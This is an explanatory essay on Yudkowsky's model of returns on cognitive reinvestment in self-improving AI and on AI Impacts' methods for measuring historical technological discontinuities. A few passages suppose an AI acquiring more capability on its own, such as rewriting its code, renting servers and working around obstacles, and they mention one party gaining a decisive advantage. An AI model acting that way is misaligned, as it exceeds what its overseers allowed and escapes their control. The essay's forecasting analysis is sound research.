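# Historical technological discontinuities as evidence on self-improving AI: the AI Impacts investigation

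## What are returns on cognitive reinvestment, and what would measuring them have required?

An "intelligence explosion" is a process in which AI improves AI so effectively that its ability soon far exceeds the human level. People who take the possibility seriously disagree a good deal about how fast the "takeoff" would be, meaning how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A faster takeoff would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

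In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the question of speed into a question about returns on investment. From 2015 a research group called AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, went at the speed of AI progress from another side. The group searched the history of bridges, aircraft, explosives and other technologies for discontinuities, meaning progress that arrives abruptly and far ahead of the past trend. Counting them gives a base rate: how often something happens in a class of comparable cases, which a forecaster can use as a starting estimate for a new case. Forecasters who work from the record of similar cases, and not from the details of the case in hand, are taking the outside view. (Someone who wants to know when the Christmas shopping will be done does better to recall last year's date than to plan out this year's trips.)

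Whether a count of past technological jumps can be evidence about self-improving AI depends on the question it is meant to answer. This section therefore begins with Yudkowsky's question and why nobody could measure the answer directly.

### From Good's argument to a quantity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

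Good did not specify how much each machine would improve on its predecessor, though he thought his conclusion unquestionable. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, every machine would still design a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. In 2012, the philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the smarter system can design.

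Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, his term for how much additional cognitive ability results when a mind, or a population of minds, uses its gains in cognitive ability to produce more of it. Those gains can go into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. In a plainer summary he posted online, Yudkowsky asked whether the process dies out or blows up.

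Yudkowsky wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley as a successor to his late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly. Hanson had already modeled an economy that runs software copies of human brains as workers, and had found that it would double in size within months. Yudkowsky set that kind of result aside because nobody in Hanson's model is smarter than a human, so it gives no information about what happens when smarter minds build still smarter ones. Little formal work existed on that narrower question. Anders Sandberg, surveying models of technological speedup in 2010, had found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur."

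### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky used an example from reactor physics to show how much could depend on one number, though he cautioned that he was not arguing by analogy. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of graphite bricks and uranium. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction cannot sustain itself if k is below one, but if k is above one, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, reaching kⁿ times its original value after n rounds.

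*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the United States Government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the pile reached a k of about 1.0006. At that value, the neutron level takes roughly 1,155 rounds to double. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* recounts that the level doubled every two minutes and that Fermi ended the run after 28 minutes, with the pile producing about half a watt.

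The neutron level in the pile took two minutes to double because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons from uranium fission are delayed, emitted later as short-lived fission products break down. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which are released at the moment of fission, the pile's k was 0.9946. That was too low to sustain a chain reaction, so the reaction had to wait for the delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky notes that with a k of 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes in Fermi's experiment would then have taken about a second and a half.

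So the speed of growth depends on both the return per round and how long a round lasts. For an AI, a round might last as long as it takes to rewrite some code, or the years it takes to build a chip factory.

Fermi could safely pull out the last control rod a few inches at a time because he understood neutrons and had calculated in advance at which layer of bricks the pile would go critical. Nobody in 2013 understood cognitive algorithms that well, and Yudkowsky did not expect calculations that good. He hoped only to learn whether self-improving AI would go critical at all, and whether it would do so slowly or violently. The comparison also fails in a way he thought important, because an AI that wants more ability, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for the easiest way to get it and work around obstacles. Economists study this behavior in firms, which is why the title includes "microeconomics".

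### Three values of k

If k is below one, the result is what Yudkowsky called an intelligence fizzle. The argument for this outcome is that most search problems are exponentially large, so each equal gain in performance takes a multiple of the effort that the previous one took. An AI that invests w units of cognitive work in itself gets back something like log(w), reinvestment brings that to log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000 and the logarithms are base ten, the first return is 3, the second is 3.0013, and the third differs from the second only from the sixth decimal place. In this world engineers could build an artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky used as his standard of human brilliance, but millions of copies would accomplish only logarithmically more than one and would not be worth what they cost.

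A k slightly above one gives "intelligence combustion", which is modeled on the world economy. Clever agents in the economy reinvest the proceeds of their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without collapsing or blowing up. On this view, no single AI counts for much beside seven billion people, and AI raises the growth rate gradually as it gets cheaper and takes over more of the work. Hanson, to whom Yudkowsky tentatively attributed the position, still expected the economy to end up doubling every month to every year.

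Yudkowsky expected a prompt k far above one, which would mean an intelligence explosion, also known as hard takeoff or "FOOM". Humans invented farming, science and computers, but they could never use the gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, and it would start with those that bring gains soonest, such as improving its own code or renting more servers. His main evidence from history was hominid evolution, in which successive improvements in cognition do not seem to have become much harder to achieve. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence for so large a conclusion, and Yudkowsky called this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" before defending a longer one. He also warned that the three scenarios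 are points on a spectrum, and that the spectrum combines several independent quantities into one.

### What one would have had to measure

To decide between the scenarios, one would need curves plotting cognitive ability against investment, with a separate curve for each thing a mind can invest in: the amount of computing power it runs on (for animals, brain size), its speed, the number of minds at work, and the quality of their algorithms. One would also need to know how much research effort went into each improvement, since that effort is itself cognitive labor, which the improvements can then increase.

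The output has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky usually defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, meaning the ability to hit narrow targets among many possibilities, using few resources, in many fields. He conceded that this corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record, and proposed using a rough everyday notion of intelligence instead.

Chess came closest to having good data because it has a rating scale, though it is only a single skill. For a fixed program, exponentially more computing power gives a linear increase in how many moves ahead it searches, and apparently in its rating, which looks like diminishing returns. Better software also raised ratings. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing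 power. The return on hardware therefore changes whenever the software does, so there is no fixed exchange rate between the two.

Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, tracks progress against calendar time, but the forecast needs progress measured against the thinking that produced it. Suppose human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, and then begin running on the computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, so infinitely many doublings would be complete after 36 months. In continuous form, let y be the subjective time the engineers have experienced and eʸ the speed of their computers. Then y′ = eʸ, with the solution y = −log(c − t), which goes to infinity at the finite date c.

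Yudkowsky did not take this figure literally. He thought there must be a difficulty curve, describing how much knowledge and ingenuity each better chip requires, and that Moore's Law reflected only how fast human engineers had advanced along it. Predicting the progress of AI engineers would require knowing the difficulty curve itself, which is hard to observe. Intel might even have adjusted its research spending to keep to the expected schedule, in which case Moore's Law would look smooth even though the difficulty curve was irregular.

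Brains provided worse evidence about these returns. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but most of the difference in ability probably comes from how the brain works rather than its size. Among humans, brain size and measured IQ correlate at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain some of that correlation. Humans are also the only species with spectacular results to study. Some of their advantage over chimpanzees may come from crossing a one-time threshold into language and accumulated knowledge. Growth records do not distinguish that kind of gain from one that more brain or better algorithms could repeat.

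No experiment had measured how thinking speed affects research, because nobody can make a human researcher think twice as fast. One can guess that mathematicians would benefit and that astronomers would spend more of their time waiting for telescope observations.

People add more minds to problems all the time, but Yudkowsky could not clearly measure the returns there either. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, while the pace of real progress looked to him roughly constant. He listed several explanations (harder problems, steps that have to happen in sequence, bad institutions), which have quite different implications for AI. He also cited the 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat a "World Team" that chose its moves by vote, typically with five thousand people voting. According to a later note in the report, Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which makes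 the example much weaker evidence.

A more basic difficulty was that in 2013 no AI was improving itself to any serious extent without outside help. There was no self-improvement loop to time yet, so direct estimates had to wait for later systems.

### The research program

When the evidence pointed in several directions, Yudkowsky asked for a causal model of what drives the trends. He reasoned that the chess ratings, the chips and the fossils are all facts about the same world, so one function with many variables ought to fit them all. Choosing whichever trend most resembles one's picture of AI would discard the rest of the evidence.

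He wanted people with a view on the intelligence explosion to begin by stating it as growth curves, which are quantitative functions from cumulative investment to output, precise enough to calculate their consequences. Each curve should then be linked explicitly to historical observations, so that those observations can count against it. For example, someone who holds that linear gains in cognition always require exponentially more hardware should explain how the human line needed only a fourfold increase in brain size. People should also state what they assume about regularity. It is logically possible for a difficulty curve to let human engineers make steady progress for decades and then turn steep just as AIs take over the research, but the coincidence should make that curve somewhat less credible.

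The work itself came in three steps. Step One applies this treatment to one person's position at a time, which mainly exposes hidden assumptions. Step Two puts the positions into a common format, with a large table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations make trouble for them. In Step Three, by far the most ambitious, researchers build a single model containing a wide range of possible curves, give simpler and more regular ones a higher starting probability, and update on history by Bayes' rule:

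P(curve | history) ∝ P(history | curve) × P(curve)

They would then read the forecast off everything that survives, not off a single best-fitting line, and vary the assumptions to see which answers hold up. Yudkowsky expected a few crude yes-or-no answers from this and no precise rates. (He also expected one of the answers to be yes, AI does explode, and said so.)

The measurement problem recurs in the middle term of the formula. For human evolution, that term is the probability of the fossil record under a given curve, and calculating it requires figures for selection pressure and cognitive ability that nobody had. A model can represent wide uncertainty about these figures, but its conclusions about AI may then be just as uncertain. Yudkowsky thought the most likely result of early attempts was "Dunno".

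Yudkowsky hoped that economists, or modelers who knew some economics, would do this work. He wanted them to have experience with mathematical economics, enough statistics to know how a model with too many parameters goes wrong, and an ability to write for the public, but he did not ask for any previous reading about intelligence explosions. He judged the full program to be the size of a PhD thesis, or else a project for several researchers with serious funding. Step One alone might be smaller but would still be difficult. MIRI set up a private mailing list for qualified people and offered to pay only for work that promised enough new answers for the money. According to MIRI (2013), Yudkowsky had already spent most of January to March framing the problem.

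### Smooth or jerky

Toward the end of the report, Yudkowsky sorted questions by whether an answer would change anyone's policy and whether anyone could hope to find it. He thought no one could hope to predict the date of an intelligence explosion. One question he thought might meet both criteria was whether its early stages would show a "relatively smooth or relatively 'jerky' growth curve". If growth is smooth enough, people can worry less about a promising system that is improving slowly today, but slow improvement is little reassurance if growth is jerky. He added that physical continuity doesn't guarantee this kind of smoothness, because a heap of uranium bricks behaves continuously at every moment and can still start a chain reaction that the people stacking them can't control.

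Here Yudkowsky's program comes closest to a search for historical jumps. Jerkiness is a property of output plotted against time, so one can look for it without knowing the difficulty curve, the research effort or the return on either. Many such plots exist for older technologies, but Yudkowsky distrusted analogies between past episodes and a mind that redesigns itself.

Yudkowsky thanks Grace for research assistance, and MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists his report alongside her own 2013 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Yudkowsky describes some questions as impossible to answer because the answers depend on causes that nobody can know. In a footnote, he credits Grace with observing that such an unknown might still correlate strongly with something people can observe, and grants that this is "a fair point."

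## Why did AI Impacts look for historical jumps instead of measuring reinvestment?

Yudkowsky recorded Grace's point only in the abstract. In her own report, which MIRI released on August 2, 2013, she tried to see how much one could learn about self-improving AI from existing records.

### Six areas of algorithms

Grace expected the smartest minds of the future to be software. Their intelligence may then improve as quickly as anyone can improve the underlying algorithms, so Grace looked at the history of existing algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) gathered figures on logic solvers, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimization software and machine learning. MIRI wanted the data "to shed light on the question of intelligence explosion microeconomics," according to its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains”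 Released*. Hanson read an early draft on the private mailing list MIRI had set up for that question.

Some of the data came from contests for satisfiability solvers, which are programs that look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Contest organizers publish how long each solver takes on each problem. Grace had 190,074 data points on 3,015 problems from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests, and found that solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, depending on the kind of problem. Chess programs gained about fifty rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year over three decades. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which is optimization where some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year.

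Grace put the gains from better algorithms at roughly 50 to 100 percent of the gains from better hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total. This estimate relies heavily on chess, Go and physics simulations. The chess estimates were very noisy, and people had picked the physics examples afterwards to show how much software had helped. For factoring, Grace could not separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware, because computing power had grown ten-thousand-fold over the same two decades.

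Grace also found that improvements tended to be incremental, with fairly smooth progress on the scale of years. Chess, Go and factoring fit this description best. Satisfiability fit it less well, since some problems took almost as long to solve two years later and others took a tiny fraction of the time. The report also included a possible exception in computer vision, though only as an anecdote. Grace quoted an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that the whole field was stunned in October 2012 when Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent in a contest where everyone else had 25. When AI Impacts later reposted the findings, it warned that they did not cover developments since 2013 and that machine learning seemed to have sped up.

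*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* used a convenience sample. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter guessed that the choice of domains depended largely on which data were easiest to get, "so as to start under the streetlight." Grace warned that easily measured qualities probably improve faster than vaguer ones that matter more.

### What the 2013 data left out

Measuring returns on cognitive reinvestment requires data on both effort and results. Ideally, Grace wanted to know how much improvement one year of an intelligent person's time produces. But even when a chess program belongs to one person, it is hard to find out how much time that person spends on it, or how many of the ideas came from a larger community. Most of her data therefore track outputs, such as speed and ratings, over time. Comparing progress with hardware doesn't solve this problem, because it gives only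 the ratio between two contributions to performance, not the research effort behind either.

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing part. Take two fields in which programs become twice as good every year. The first employs 100 researchers throughout, so every doubling costs 100 researcher-years. The second has to double its staff every year to keep up the pace, so its doublings cost 100 researcher-years, then 200, then 400. Their performance graphs are identical. Now let the programs take over the research, and suppose that a program twice as good does twice as much of it. In the first field the next doublings take a year, six months and three months, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. In the second, every doubling still takes a year. (If the second field had needed to quadruple its staff every year, its doublings would now take one year, two years, four years,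 and progress would be petering out.)

Grace suggested that if algorithms robustly become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. In the example, this estimate holds for the second field and fails badly for the first. In the same introduction, she cautioned that raw rates of improvement are not strong indicators of what happens after human-level AI, when researchers will be more productive and investment will probably be larger. She proposed studying how outputs relate to inputs in fields with different amounts of effort, and thought the effect of team size on progress could help show whether AI could feed back into AI research. Her report has no data on that effect, and she listed inputs among the things to investigate next.

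Units were also a problem, because whether progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on the measure, and one can nearly always find another measure that reverses the answer. Grace thought that the right measure for predicting whether self-improvement would accelerate is probably the one that also applies to the inputs. Chess rating points don't qualify, because they aren't an input to writing a better chess program.

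Still, Grace thought a sudden jump in progress could be informative even if nobody knows how many people were working on the problem. That number probably stays roughly stable over a few years, so one can tentatively attribute the jump to something other than extra staff. Without a headcount, smooth progress is compatible with almost any return on effort.

### The reasons Grace gave in 2015

By January 2015 Grace was collecting examples of jumps from technology in general. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) explains that the question "will AI progress be discontinuous?" is a good one to investigate, mainly because the answer determines which other evidence is worth having. People try to predict human-level AI by extrapolating current progress, watching how fast automation replaces workers, or tracking the performance of AI systems. These methods are useful if human-level AI arrives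 through the continuation of existing processes, but much less useful if it arrives abruptly.

Suppose AI ability on some scale has risen by two points a year and now stands at 40, with human level at 100. Extrapolation gives thirty more years. But if a single advance could be worth thirty years of progress, human-level AI might arrive next year, and no one could tell from the past trend. Grace saw a hint in some very preliminary research that AI researchers might expect such a jump. When asked about rates of progress, they gave answers that implied much later dates for human-level AI than when asked directly when it would arrive. She acknowledged that the discrepancy could have many other explanations.

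This is a good reason to study the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't favor studying jumps over measuring reinvestment. Extrapolation would fail just as badly if recursive feedback made progress faster and faster without any single jump. Another of Grace's reasons, tractability, does favor jumps. She guessed that one could make progress on the question because plenty of evidence bears on it, including patterns in other technologies and theories about why some of them advanced unevenly. She also already had a list of cases, with nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors at the top.

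Grace mentioned two other attractions with less emphasis, one of which was the "exciting degree of disagreement" about the question. AI Impacts later gave this more weight in its list of *Promising research projects* (2018). It noted that well-informed people held views on fast takeoff that the known arguments did not seem to explain, which suggested that AI Impacts was missing some important considerations.

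The other reason to look for historical jumps was to get advance notice of abrupt, world-changing developments. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), a jump makes it more likely that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or that a single deployment of a new system matters enormously. Arguably neither can happen without a large discontinuity, so the importance of preparing for them depends on how likely a discontinuity is.

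### A grant and a bounty

AI Impacts probably didn't choose to look for historical jumps because of its 2015 grant, since the search was already under way. The grant came from the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and the money was donated by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. In its project summary, AI Impacts described two current projects and promised to continue both. One searched the record of other technologies for jumps, to find out whether AI might jump too, and the other compared the computing power of brains and supercomputers.

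In August 2015, AI Impacts offered money for examples of either abrupt technological progress or people acting decades ahead to avert a risk (Grace 2015, *Introducing research bounties*). It would pay around $50 to $500 for a good case of abrupt progress, with the top amount for an example as good as nuclear weapons. Ideally the example would represent more than twenty times normal annual progress, happen in less than a year, and show up in a broad measure, such as the adoption of a whole category of software rather than one version. Entrants had to send one paragraph of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", with sources. The offer closed on November 3, 2016.

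The bounty paid nothing for reports of technologies that had improved smoothly, so it skewed the collection toward jumps. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged this kind of skew across the whole search. It said the goal was to learn roughly how easy large discontinuities are to find and when they tend to arise, not to establish how frequent they are in a well-specified class. Establishing their frequency would have been hard, partly because good data are rarely available.

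### From a function to a frequency

Yudkowsky had asked about a function:

ability gained = f(cognitive work invested)

He wanted to know the shape of f, and what happens when the ability gained does the cognitive work of the next round. People who use the historical search as a base rate are asking about a fraction:

frequency of jumps = trends with a jump ÷ trends examined

The fraction differs from the function in three ways. AI Impacts measured progress against calendar time instead of cognitive work, so a decade in which ten people worked on a technology counts the same as a decade in which ten thousand did. It reduced the shape of each curve to whether progress ever jumped past a threshold, which it set at ten years of past progress. It also studied other technologies in place of AI. The two hypothetical fields from earlier, one headed for an explosion and the other for steady growth,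 would each count as one trend with no jumps.

But the fraction requires only dated records of performance. It can also be relevant to an intelligence explosion, even though it doesn't measure one. When Daniel Filan interviewed Grace in 2021 for *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she called a big jump near human level "sort of distinct from an intelligence explosion," but added that a discovery might take the world from roughly its present state to AI that is starting such an explosion. In that case, the jump would remove the warning, and recursive feedback would drive the progress that followed.

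Grace's January 2015 post asked how fast and how unexpected the leaps had been, and whether they usually came from a huge insight, a newly discovered natural phenomenon or a large upfront investment. She also wanted to know how often leaps happened, but that question was less prominent at the start. She emphasized rarity more clearly in her 2017 interview with Tucker Davey, *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*, where she gave the main implication as "big jumps are fairly rare, so that should not be the default expectation." By April 2020 AI Impacts had extended the search to 37 technological trends.

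### Progress without feedback

AI Impacts also separated the two questions on its wiki. The site map lists the historical search under "pace of AI progress without feedback", a heading in the category "speed of AI transition", next to a project on how long AI takes to pass from the weakest to the strongest human performance at a task. "Takeoff speed" has a separate entry.

AI Impacts seems to have used history to estimate how AI would progress if better AI did not speed up AI research. The effect of that feedback would then be estimated separately and added to the baseline. If so, the search does not answer even the most similar of Yudkowsky's questions, whether growth would be smooth or jerky, because he was asking about the early stages of an intelligence explosion, when AI is already speeding up AI research.

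The heading is weak evidence of what Grace had in mind in 2015, though. AI Impacts has not written the page that would explain it, and other pages in the wiki have an edit date of September 2022, so the heading may have been added years after the search began.

### Did the search replace direct measurement?

A podcast comes closest to explicitly recasting the question. In *How well can we actually predict the future?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced Wiblin's interview with Grace by describing the controversy over an intelligence explosion, which they glossed as a sudden jump in AI capability. They suggested that "One way to tackle this" was to ask for the base rate of big discontinuities in any technology. Neither Grace's founding posts nor AI Impacts' later accounts present the search for discontinuities as a replacement for measuring reinvestment, so "recasting" is an interpretation.

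The group's other plans count against a strong version of that interpretation. *Possible Empirical Investigations* (AI Impacts, February 2015) proposed estimating the size of the AI field over time, the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers, and changes in the number of scientists and engineers. The 2013 report lacked these inputs. In the interview with Davey, Grace argued that people shouldn't talk as if the feedback loop could run at any speed, because one can already estimate "how many extra IQ points of AI you get for a year of research," which is close to Yudkowsky's question.

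The 2018 project list includes "Quantitatively model an intelligence explosion". AI Impacts wrote there that the full loop did not yet exist but that something similar to each part did, since research effort produces scientific progress, scientific progress produces better AI, and better AI can do more tasks. It proposed measuring each link separately and then calculating how fast the full loop would run. AI Impacts marked four of the list's eight projects as in progress, but not this one. It also conceded, in its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress* page, that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could make the argument from an intelligence explosion strong. So AI Impacts put its effort into jumps and left the direct measurement open for itself or anyone else.

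Grace has also given reasons beyond those of 2015. She told Filan that the big questions about AI are hard to answer directly, so the group breaks them into smaller ones until it reaches one it can answer, such as whether there were fairly good cotton gins just before Eli Whitney's. If somebody claims that AI will make a huge jump, a natural check is to ask whether huge jumps happen in general and whether AI is different. She also said that her background in human ecology and philosophy made her less well equipped for projects that require a lot of machine learning, and that this was one reason the group tended toward historical work.

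Two other reasons are plausible, though nobody at AI Impacts is on record as giving them for this choice. Grace had learned in 2013 how hard it is to find out how much human effort an improvement took, and that probably influenced her. The group was also small, with the equivalent of about two full-time staff in 2018. To model the loop, it would have had to measure every link before getting any answer, whereas a single case of abrupt progress was useful by itself, and people outside the group could submit one.

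## How did the investigation define and measure a discontinuity?

Besides offering the bounty, AI Impacts gathered candidates by asking on Facebook and Quora, taking suggestions from friends, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It collected about ninety suggestions, and by December 2019 it had not fully investigated around fifty of them. Different people had worked on the cases since 2015, using different methods, so in 2019 the group tried to make the collection more consistent. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure it settled on.

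### From a suggestion to a series of records

Some suggestions named a technology, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton. Others named a trend, such as the height of buildings. The researchers had to pick a metric, and most technologies can be measured in many ways. A better gin could raise the amount of cotton that a worker gins in a day, lower the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or change the number of workers who get hurt. The gin might be a jump by one of these measures and ordinary progress by the others. The researchers preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump, which added to the skew from the bounty. They also needed usable data, and they set aside many suggestions for which they found none.

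AI Impacts avoided metrics on which a jump would be easy to find but mean little, such as the rate at which a particular shop delivered seltzer to Grace's street around the time her household learned that the shop was the cheapest. It also ignored quantities that nobody tries to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and close relatives of metrics already known to contain a jump. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, so does explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb, and one could invent such metrics indefinitely.

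For each metric, the researchers recorded the best performance they were confident of at each date. If a source put a 1909 record between 10 and 12, they entered 10. If they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. This avoids overstating a record, but an entry that is too low makes the next record look like a bigger jump. They therefore sometimes noted where the higher figure would have mattered. They searched most thoroughly just before a suspected jump, because a missing record there could make two ordinary steps look like one large one.

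### The formula

For each new record, AI Impacts asked how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, and then subtracted the years that had actually passed:

discontinuity in years = (progress since the last data point ÷ past rate of progress) − years since the last data point

In symbols, let y₀ be the last data point, at time t₀, and y₁ the new one, at time t₁. If progress has followed a straight line since some earlier point yₛ, at time tₛ, the past rate r and the discontinuity D are

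r = (y₀ − yₛ) / (t₀ − tₛ)

D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

In AI Impacts' example, progress had averaged two units a year, and the last data point, five years ago, was 600 units. A new development now reaches 800 units. Those 200 units of progress would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The subtraction matters when records are far apart. If a technology does not improve for a century and then makes exactly a century's worth of progress in one step, the discontinuity is zero.

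Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, not by a constant amount. For these exponential trends one uses logarithms, which turn equal percentage gains into equal steps:

g = (ln y₀ − ln yₛ) / (t₀ − tₛ)

D = (ln y₁ − ln y₀) / g − (t₁ − t₀)

Suppose the metric in the example stood at 400 units a century before it reached 600. The average is still two units a year, but the growth rate is now about 0.41 percent a year. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 would take 71 years, and the discontinuity shrinks from 95 years to 66.

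AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures discontinuities in years, which puts bridges, explosives and superconductors on one scale. A discontinuity is "substantial" if it is at least ten years. Substantial discontinuities are "moderate" if they are under 100 years and "large" if they are 100 years or more.

### Why first entries don't count

The formula doesn't give a usable result for the first item of any kind. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one. The past rate was zero, so, as AI Impacts points out, this one step counted as infinitely many years of progress. Using logarithms doesn't solve the problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

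This sort of jump happens once for every quantity that starts at zero, however gradually the technology develops afterward, so counting these jumps would reveal very little about how often an ongoing trend jumps. AI Impacts treated them as a separate phenomenon. It also required at least two earlier data points before considering a record as a possible discontinuity, since a single point can't establish a rate of progress.

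New inventions can still qualify. The first transatlantic telegraph cable counts as a jump in the speed of messages, because ships had been carrying messages across the ocean for centuries. AI Impacts argues that an important new technology should generally improve some broader measure of what people were already trying to achieve. That seems plausible to me as a rule of thumb for technologies like the telegraph, but it works only if someone finds and measures the broader quantity. AI Impacts concedes that it may have systematically failed to look properly at very broad metrics for unusual technologies.

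### Choosing the past trend

Estimating the past rate of progress takes judgment, though the arithmetic after that is easy. The researchers assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they did not usually look for a better-fitting curve. They tended to call a trend linear if it did not bend upward, and leaned toward exponential in ambiguous cases. They reconsidered this choice at each data point, based on the record so far, so they could treat the same trend as linear in one century and exponential in the next.

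Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress in Technological Trends*, an independent investigation, shows how much the assumed shape of a trend can affect the size of a discontinuity. Sempere collected record times for traveling around the Earth. In 1931 an aircraft cut the record by 13 days, which put it 11 years ahead of a linear trend in days and about 40 years ahead of a linear trend in the logarithm of days. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the first trend and 27.5 years ahead of the second. The logarithmic trend is more sensible here, because the linear trend in days would soon have predicted negative travel times. Sempere concluded that whether any point is a discontinuity depends on the model used to extrapolate.

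The starting year can matter even more than the shape, because AI Impacts took the average rate between two endpoints instead of fitting a line through all the points. When the Eiffel Tower reached 300 meters in 1889, the tallest structure built before it was the Washington Monument, at 169 meters. The record had risen by an average of about 1.4 centimeters a year since 10,000 BC, so AI Impacts measured the tower as a discontinuity of roughly 10,000 years. In the same series, the Washington Monument is also a large discontinuity, though it beat the previous record by only nine meters. AI Impacts also tracked the tallest freestanding structure in existence at each date, a height that can decrease when a building collapses. For that series, AI Impacts started the current trend in 1874, which gives a past rate of 2.2 meters a year and makes the Eiffel Tower a discontinuity of only 54 years.

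A longer baseline can make jumps look smaller. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports that no record was more than ten years ahead of a single linear trend across the whole series. When the researchers split the series into several linear trends, they found discontinuities of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

When progress suddenly sped up, the researchers also had to decide when to start expecting the faster rate. They did so only after two jumps in a row, starting a new trend at the third point. This is reasonable, since a single jump might be a fluke, but it means that a second jump soon after the first is still measured against a mostly slow trend. In Egypt, for example, the Pyramid of Djoser and the Meidum Pyramid were built about forty years apart, and each counts as a discontinuity of more than a thousand years.

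### The robustness judgment

The procedure can produce very large discontinuities from very little data. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, counts as a 1,465-year discontinuity in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, based on two earlier crossings about five centuries apart. Book production in Western Europe was repeatedly a hundred years ahead of its trend. In AI Impacts' 2020 update, *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace says this is not very surprising for a somewhat noisy trend with one data point per century.

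A researcher judged, without a formula, whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the ones that passed "robust". A departure is less surprising if the earlier trend was short, sparse, noisy or inconsistent, so a more ambiguous trend requires a larger jump. Columbus's voyage did not qualify because the trend before it was too short. The Meidum Pyramid did not qualify either, because it was unclear what to expect after the Pyramid of Djoser.

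A smaller discontinuity can therefore count as robust when a larger one does not, even for the same object. The Eiffel Tower's 54-year discontinuity counts as robust, though the recent trend had only four points and the researchers found it a bit questionable. Its 10,000-year discontinuity does not, because there had been little ongoing progress to depart from. I think both judgments are defensible, but another researcher might have made them differently.

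Grace acknowledges that the judgments are her own. She had corrected enough errors in the data to be sure that more remained. She would not have been surprised if further checking had changed the list of robust events by one or two entries, but a gain or loss of more than three would have surprised her.

### Ship size under different curves

The history of warships is a good test of the method because the choice of curve changes the answer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses data that Wikipedia contributors compiled on the British Royal Navy's first-rate ships of the line from 1637 to 1876. It includes only ships that set a new size record and measures size mainly in tonnage by "builder's old measurement", an estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width.

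AI Impacts treated growth as linear through 1804 and exponential after that, and found eleven discontinuities, each equal to between 10 and 77 years of growth at the previous rate. The largest came from HMS *Warrior* in 1860. The tonnage record had grown from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 4,236 tons, or about 0.46 percent a year. *Warrior* measured 6,039 tons, an increase of 43 percent, which would have taken 77 years at that rate.

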